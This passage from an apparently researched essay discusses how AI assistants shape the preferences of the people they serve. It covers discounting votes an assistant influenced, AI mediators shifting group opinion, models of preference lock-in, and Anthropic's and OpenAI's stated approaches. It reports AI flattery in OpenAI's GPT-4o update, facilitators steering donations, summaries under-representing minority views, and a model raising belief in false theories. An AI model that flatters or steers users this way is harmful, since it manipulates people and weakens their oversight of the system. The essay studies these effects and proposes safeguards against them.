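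Discounting preferences is easy to defend when they are used as evidence. A doctor who learns that a patient was standing next to a heater gives less weight to the thermometer reading, and this wrongs nobody. If the company treats the 600 votes as evidence that a companion-like assistant serves people well, it should give less weight to votes that resulted from false claims.

When the vote is meant to decide the matter, each of the 150 people has a claim to an equal say. They are adults who will have to live with the result, and most of them did nothing wrong. Ordinary elections count ballots shaped by advertising, families and lies, and no official subtracts the ones that a misleading campaign produced. A government with the power to subtract them could call any unwelcome result manipulation.

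The company could reply that equality also supports the discount, because by converting 150 people it gained far more influence than any single user had, and the 400 who still want a reserved assistant lose as a result. That is a serious complaint against the company, but taking away the votes of the people it influenced is an odd way to answer it. Democracies usually deal with unfair influence by limiting it beforehand or by holding the vote again. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign for the candidate who had won the first round. The court didn't try to work out which ballots the campaign had produced. The whole country voted again in May 2025, though without that candidate, whom the authorities had barred.

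So the company should decide before the vote what the vote is for. Coyne thinks an assistant's tone is mostly for the designers to decide, since no objective standard settles it and the company has a stake in how its product speaks. On that view, the company could run a survey, discount the answers as it sees fit, and take responsibility for the choice. Coyne would give the public authority over questions such as whether an assistant should take sides in a political controversy. A companion-like manner seems to fall between tone and political questions, because it can change how people live as well as how a product sounds.

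The company shouldn't announce a binding vote and then treat the ballots as evidence. Coyne warns of something close to "agency laundering," in which designers say others made a decision while keeping most of the control. If the company adjusted the count in private and then presented A's victory as the users' choice, users would get the blame for harm from a decision the company had largely made.

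A single person's feedback can be both evidence and a vote. If the company doubts the 150 users' ratings, it could discount them when it studies whether the assistant is good for people. It could still count those users' votes in full when it sets the default, because it accepts their right to decide.

### When a mediator moves opinions and then summarizes them

The company in the assistant vote shapes opinions over months before counting them, but an AI mediator does both within an hour. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes one such mediator, the Habermas Machine, designed to write statements that a divided group can accept. Group members, usually five, privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many candidate statements, and another predicts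 how each member would rank them. A ranked-choice count of the predicted rankings, weighting members equally, narrows the drafts to a few, which the members rank themselves. They then criticize the winner, and the machine repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

In tests with British participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups also became less evenly split, with the gap between the shares on either side of a question growing by about eight percentage points on average. The gap did not change among people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so the machine seems to have caused the shift. However, groups converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general.

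The shift was large enough that a vote taken before the discussion would have had the opposite result from one taken afterward. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%.

Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups had moved toward whichever side the machine's statements favored. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the AI did not explain the shifts. This is reassuring, but the test covered only about 125 group discussions, and it measured how far a statement leaned toward one side, so it could miss influence through emphasis or tone. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so we can't tell where opinion on those questions would have gone without it.

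The shift isn't a reason to discount the later opinions automatically. People hold discussions so that they can change their minds, which would be pointless if only their initial opinions counted. If the statements conveyed the members' own reasons faithfully, the shift would pass most tests of how a preference was formed. The machine did well on one measure of faithfulness. The minority made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

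Later systems have done worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models summarize 3,000 written opinions and found that they consistently under-represented minority views, though the automated judge that scored the summaries agreed only moderately with human judges. Such summaries discount minority opinions without anyone having decided to, and the people who hold those opinions may never notice.

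*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators in groups of three that discussed how to divide a donation budget among three of nine charities. The groups' decisions helped determine where $7,200 went. Facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but it did change some allocations. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one style of facilitator and 3.8 points less with another. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators often repeated unusual proposals while summarizing, which made those proposals more prominent. The analysis of allocations was exploratory and covered several charities, so it needs repeating, but the effect on the Global Fund for Women was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

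Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said that it made sure everyone was heard, but their shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before. A company that asked users whether the process had been fair would have learned nothing about the steering. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) therefore recommends that developers evaluate the quality of the discussion instead of participants' satisfaction.

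Facilitators don't always affect the outcome. In an experiment reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose the best city for a sporting event, with the relevant facts scattered among the members. An AI facilitator got them to share more of the facts, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision. That task had a right answer, however, and opinions about charities or asylum may be easier to change because the group has no right answer to check them against.

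AI mediation can also change the result by changing who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. No correction to the recorded votes can recover the views of people who stayed away.

An organizer could address much of this by recording opinions before and after the discussion and publishing both, and by randomly assigning some groups to a different AI model, a human mediator or no mediator. If opinions shifted the same way in every group, the arguments probably caused the shift. If they shifted only with one model, the organizer should hold the discussion again before anyone acts on the result.

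### Who should administer the discount

The company has the records that a discount requires, including its training objectives, the conversations and the holdout data. It also has the strongest motive to misuse them. Anyone who can choose the discounting procedure after seeing the vote totals can determine which option wins. In the example, a company that earns more from companion-like assistants could announce that it had thrown out all 150 tainted votes, which sounds scrupulous, but A would still win by 450 to 400. A competitor that sells a reserved assistant could insist on restoring the baseline instead.

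The discount rule should be public before the vote and should treat influence toward either option the same way. An outside auditor could draw the holdout group, since a company that chose its own could fill it with people who already liked the product. The auditor would publish the raw count next to the adjusted one, with the margin of error. If the adjustment changed the winner, or the margin of error included a tie, the company would have to ask everyone again instead of declaring a result.

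An auditor can estimate how many votes the assistant created, but has no special authority to decide whether those votes should count. A randomly selected panel of users could make that decision, which is close to what Coyne means by giving annotators authority. Software can make the decision easy to carry out and inspect. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the vote-counting step inside the Habermas Machine as a transparent lever that an organizer could set to give minority opinions more weight. The same lever could be used to discount votes the assistant created, so people need to know who is allowed to set it.

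Users should be told if their votes count for less. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a recurring criticism of AI mediators, that it isn't enough for participants to endorse a statement if they can't trace and contest how it represents them. Companies should be at least as open about discounts, and having to explain the discount to each affected user would also be a useful check on the method. A company that can't tell a user why their particular vote counts for less probably has only an average estimate of the AI's influence across users, which is better used to decide whether to hold the vote again than to discount individual votes.

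The stakes for each person are lower for training data, and nobody could hold a panel for every batch of ratings. The company could apply the weights itself under a published rule and let an auditor compare the assistant's behavior with and without the weights. In either case, the rule should be approved by people the assistant has not already persuaded, or the company's influence will enter the count again through them.

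## What to do when no unshaped preferences remain

After enough years of general use, a company may be unable to find anyone whom AI assistants have not already influenced. Someone who first used a chatbot at 13 has no adult preferences that formed without one, so the company cannot compare their present preferences with earlier adult ones. People who avoid assistants still read articles and emails that assistants helped to write, and they have friends who use assistants, so they cannot serve as an uninfluenced control group. Developers also train each new model on text and ratings from people who have used earlier models, which passes old influence on to people who are new to the system.

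### Mathematical models of the loop

Nobody has followed this loop in real life for decades, so researchers have modeled it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a system that generates several items in each round, lets users pick the ones they like, and trains its next version on the picks. The users' preferences $w_t$ then move toward the average features $\bar\varphi_{t+1}$ of what the new version produces:

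$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\, w_t + \beta\, \bar\varphi_{t+1}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how quickly users come to like what they see. A share $\eta$ of the training data comes from users' picks, and the rest from a fixed outside source, such as real photographs.

Wei and colleagues prove that if the system trains only on picks, then for every item there is a possible end state in which the model produces only that item and users want only that item. They also prove that a system that starts close enough to such a state will reach it, provided no other item has the same features. Their requirement for "close enough" is strict, since the item must already make up more than three quarters of the output. They prove that with enough outside data, there is only one end state, and the system reaches it from any starting point.

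The main simulation used a formula in place of users of an image generator. When the simulated users started out wanting only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, all ten categories of image stayed at roughly equal shares.

The simulation is weaker evidence about changing preferences than it may seem. Wei and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, which left at least 82% of the users' original preference in place after 20 rounds, so the generator ended up producing airplanes mainly because the users had wanted them from the start. The theorem about outside data is also far from practical. Even for users who choose almost at random, it guarantees a single end state only if picks make up less than a sixth of the data. For users as selective as the simulated ones, the limit is about one item in ten billion.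 The simulation was stable with 10%, so the true limit must be much looser, but the theorem doesn't show where it is.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model beliefs instead of tastes. In their model, $n$ users and one AI adviser all estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy observations of it and also consults the adviser, which has formed its estimate from the users' own. The users treat the adviser as an independent source, so they unknowingly count their own opinions twice, and the adviser learns from the result. If $\lambda_1$ is the weight the adviser gives to users' beliefs and $\lambda_2$ is the weight they give to the adviser's, Qiu and colleagues prove that the group becomes locked into a false belief whenever

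$$n\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both weights are above 0.1. Below the threshold, the group finds the truth. Even a huge number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in, because people may trust each opinion less when it comes from a larger crowd. The theorem also assumes users never realize where the adviser's opinions come from.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them consult an AI authority about four controversial topics from Reddit. On every topic, opinions gathered near one extreme. Simulated people may converge more easily than real people, particularly when their prompts specify how much to trust the authority.

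Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in real use, in about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models held through another website over a year. By their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures declined, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Something else may have changed on those dates, and people's messages reflect what they use a chatbot for, which may not be what they care about. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and it is the only evidence from real users in any of these modeling papers.

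*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models how assistants could slow changes in a whole society's values. Each of its 1,000 simulated people has an assistant and is drawn toward three things: their neighbors' values, the values that suit current circumstances, and the assistant's somewhat outdated picture of what they value. The paper proves a formula for a single person without neighbors. If the best values for the circumstances change by $v$ at each step, the person trails behind them by

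$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w}\, v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its picture, and $w$ is how fast the person learns from experience. With the paper's default values ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$), the person is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, they would be 20 steps behind.

In an extension of the model, institutions also follow public opinion, so when people change slowly, their circumstances do too. If institutions adapt as fast as people learn, circumstances change at a third of their original speed, and the gap between people and circumstances shrinks from 40 to about 13 steps' worth of the original change. A researcher who compared people with the society around them would find a much smaller problem, even though the assistants' pull was as strong as before.

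Usage data wouldn't reveal the problem either. The simulated people use an assistant less when its picture of them is wrong, but not when they and the assistant are both out of date. In one simulation where circumstances changed suddenly, people with strongly anchored assistants stayed badly adapted and kept using the assistants.

The paper assumes that everyone has an assistant and that society is always changing for the better. It acknowledges that anchoring could protect people if society were changing for the worse, for example by eroding human rights. It proposes weakening an assistant's pull when the user's values are far from the ones that suit the circumstances. To do this exactly, a developer would need to know which values those are, which is harder than knowing what people would have wanted without AI.

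### Four substitutes for a baseline

A company could keep a permanent holdout group, record preferences before launch, compare its users with a rival's, or release new versions to different people at different times. None of these methods can recover what people would have wanted if AI systems had never existed, but they are more useful for measuring the effect of the next change to its system.

Permanent holdout groups wouldn't have to be large. A company needs about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the one on X. The main drawback is that people in the holdout group go without a useful product for years, and those who agree to this may be unusual. They can also use a rival's product or be influenced through friends. If the holdout starts late, its members may still be affected by their earlier use, because switching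 the algorithm off in the X experiment did not reverse the effect of switching it on. After ten years, even a perfect holdout group would have lived differently in other ways, such as missing out on things that assistants teach people, so the difference between the groups would include good influence as well as bad.

A company can survey people's preferences fairly cheaply before they first use a product, but it can't collect that record afterward. The record also leaves out people not yet born and questions nobody thought to ask. A survey from before ChatGPT would be free of ChatGPT's influence but not that of recommender systems. The longer a company relies on an old record, the more likely it is to penalize changes people made for good reasons.

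Wei and colleagues estimated the cost of a related safeguard, which is to keep adding outside data so that four rare categories of image each keep at least 8% of the output. They assumed that images in these categories cost 25 to 30 times as much as the most common ones. In their units, an equal mix of all categories met the target at 65,600 per round but missed it at 41,000, while a mix chosen by their algorithm met it at about 44,000. The saving is large, but the system needs new outside data every round, and people would increasingly produce those data with AI. Whoever selects the outside data also gains a great deal of influence over what people come to want, because those data largely determine where the system ends up.

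Researchers can compare the effects of rival assistants by paying people to use a randomly assigned one for a few months, which costs much less than maintaining a permanent holdout group. Without random assignment, the results would also reflect differences between the people who choose each assistant. But the comparison can't detect influence that the assistants share. If all the leading assistants flatter their users and make them less willing to apologize, comparing two of them may show no difference.

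**Staggered releases.** A company could give a new version to randomly chosen users or towns some months before everyone else. This would improve on the release dates that Qiu and colleagues used, because an event that affected everyone at once would not be mistaken for an effect of the new version. The company would have to run two versions and delay any improvements for some users. It would learn only how the effects of the new version differ from those of the old one, and only until everyone had the new version. OpenAI finished releasing its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 a day after it began, which left no time to detect a change in users' preferences that takes weeks.

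The best of these options for an assistant already in wide use is probably a staggered release in which users answer the same questions before and after. The company should also keep the first set of answers permanently. If each yearly version moved people by another 0.1 standard deviations, every release might look harmless, but after ten years people would have moved by a full standard deviation.

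### Limiting influence as it happens

A company that can't work out how much to discount its users' preferences could instead limit what its system does to them from now on. Of the limits that Kanwal and Tran propose, the one on factual error is the least dependent on a baseline. Number the beliefs on which a person's preferences depend, and let $e_j(t)$ be how far belief $j$ is from the best available evidence at step $t$. An acceptable policy keeps the expected error at the next step from exceeding the present one, for every belief $j$:

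$$e_j(t) \geq \mathbb{E}\big[e_j(t+1)\big].$$

The system may leave a mistake as it is, but it must not make mistakes worse on average. For beliefs that people can express as probabilities, Kanwal and Tran suggest measures such as the Brier score, which for a single claim is the squared distance from the truth. If a patient is 70% sure of the false claim that a treatment causes infertility, the error is $0.7^2 = 0.49$. An assistant that lowers the patient's confidence to 20% reduces the error to 0.04, while one that raises it to 80% increases the error to 0.64 and breaks the rule.

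The rule is based on what people end up believing, so it covers true statements that mislead. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, a model instructed to be accurate still raised belief in mostly false theories. Checking people's beliefs would flag most of those conversations, which would pass a check of the model's claims.

A company could test this limit by asking a sample of users what they believe before and after a conversation, since little else is likely to change their minds in that time. A year-long test would again need a control group, because a user's errors might have come from a friend or a newspaper. The questions can also influence the answers. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people often form preferences when asked about them. Someone also has to decide what the evidence supports. Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreements and advise caution where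 there is little reliable evidence, so the limit would apply more easily to medicine than to politics.

Their other limits are harder to measure, and a system could satisfy any of the five without serving the person well.

| What is limited | What the developer has to measure | How a system could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The person's beliefs and the evidence | By influencing tastes or feelings instead |
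| Conflict between short-term wants and longer-term values | How often the two favor different choices | By weakening the longer-term values |
| Regret at the end | Whether the person would prefer a different course of events | By changing the standards they judge it by |
| Total shift in preferences | Preferences under the system and under a baseline policy | By causing shifts that cancel out on average |
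| Loss of future options | How much control the person has over what happens next | By preserving options the person doesn't care about |

Alice, who asked her assistant to help her eat better, illustrates the problem with limiting inner conflict. An assistant could end her conflict by helping her resist fast food or by soothing her until she no longer cared about her health. The limits partly compensate for each other, because soothing her this way would probably change her preferences a lot. But the measures and thresholds are still undecided, and Kanwal and Tran give no formula for preserving options.

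The limit on the total shift needs a baseline, but the baseline does not have to be unshaped. A developer could build a deliberately neutral version of today's assistant and limit how far the commercial version moves people's preferences from where the neutral one would leave them. This would not undo past influence, but it would keep the developer from adding much more. Kanwal and Tran also hold that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. It would make sense to start with assistants that people use daily for personal matters and to leave out tools such as spell-checkers.

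### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said they do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Claude should avoid flattering people or encouraging excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection." For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

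This is an endorsement test, but in an ordinary conversation Claude has to guess what the person would endorse. That guess is a less reliable safeguard if months of talking with Claude have changed the answer. Askell and colleagues also give Claude a standard that doesn't depend on the individual user. Claude can draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, which treats flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as harmful, and moralizing as disrespectful. Most of that wisdom predates chatbots, so it can serve as a rough record from before launch. It is too general to settle whether a particular user talks to Claude too much, but it gives a reason to worry about a companion app that leaves someone with fewer friends, even if they say they are happy.

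Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the intentions described in the constitution. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the Anthropic preference model they used did not reduce disempowering replies, which is a reason for caution.

In May 2025, OpenAI said it believed that the changes in its failed GPT-4o update, including a new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In the terms used for discounting, OpenAI had given users' approval too much weight relative to its other evidence. It also had no test for flattery that a model had to pass before release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, noted that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. Willison (2025) quotes its admission that OpenAI had "focused too much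 on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI still considered the ratings often useful and did not promise to stop using them. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when users in small tests liked the model. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early. Blocking a release on the judgment of expert testers is sensible, since their doubts about this update turned out to be justified. But the promised changes concern how the model behaves, and none involves checking whether users want different things after months with it. Volunteers who enjoy trying new models are also a poor sample for finding out.

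The two approaches could work together. Anthropic's standard applies within each conversation, including ones that no tester foresaw, while OpenAI's checks can stop a bad version before it reaches the public. Under both, the company judges its own influence, so an outside auditor would still need to survey users before and after a release.

### How far ahead users must look

Companies sometimes say that users can steer a system by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. They decide deliberately whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long they continue. They listen longer to the singer's songs, so a service that maximizes listening time tends to play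 those.

Suppose that each calm song is worth 10 to this user and each of the singer's songs is worth 8. Refusing the singer's song costs the user 8 now. If the service then switches to calm music, the user gains 2 at every later step. Shirali proves that when other users' habits push the service strongly toward the tempting option, steering is worthwhile only if the user looks ahead by more than

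$$\frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

steps, where $r(b)$ is the value of the better option and $r(a)$ is the value of the tempting one. Here that is $10/2 = 5$ steps. A user who looks less far ahead accepts the singer's songs every time, and the service has no reason to change.

A button that lets users signal disinterest for a small loss of utility makes steering easier. If pressing it lowers the user's utility by 1, and the singer's songs keep them listening twice as long as calm ones, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button helps because the user can show what they want without giving up the tempting songs entirely.

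These results are theorems that Shirali did not test on real users. They assume that people know what is good for them, that their interests stay fixed during a session, and that the service knows how each type of user behaves. Offering the button would benefit neither the service nor its users if the service ignored it.

The assumption of fixed interests matters most for shaped preferences. If months of recommendations raised the value of the singer's songs from 8 to 9.5, a user without the button would have to look 20 steps ahead instead of 5. If the value rose above 10, the user would no longer want to steer the service toward calm music. Controls that depend on users' own wishes therefore work best early. A company could offer them at sign-up and ask what the user would like more and less of, before its recommendations have much chance to change the answer.
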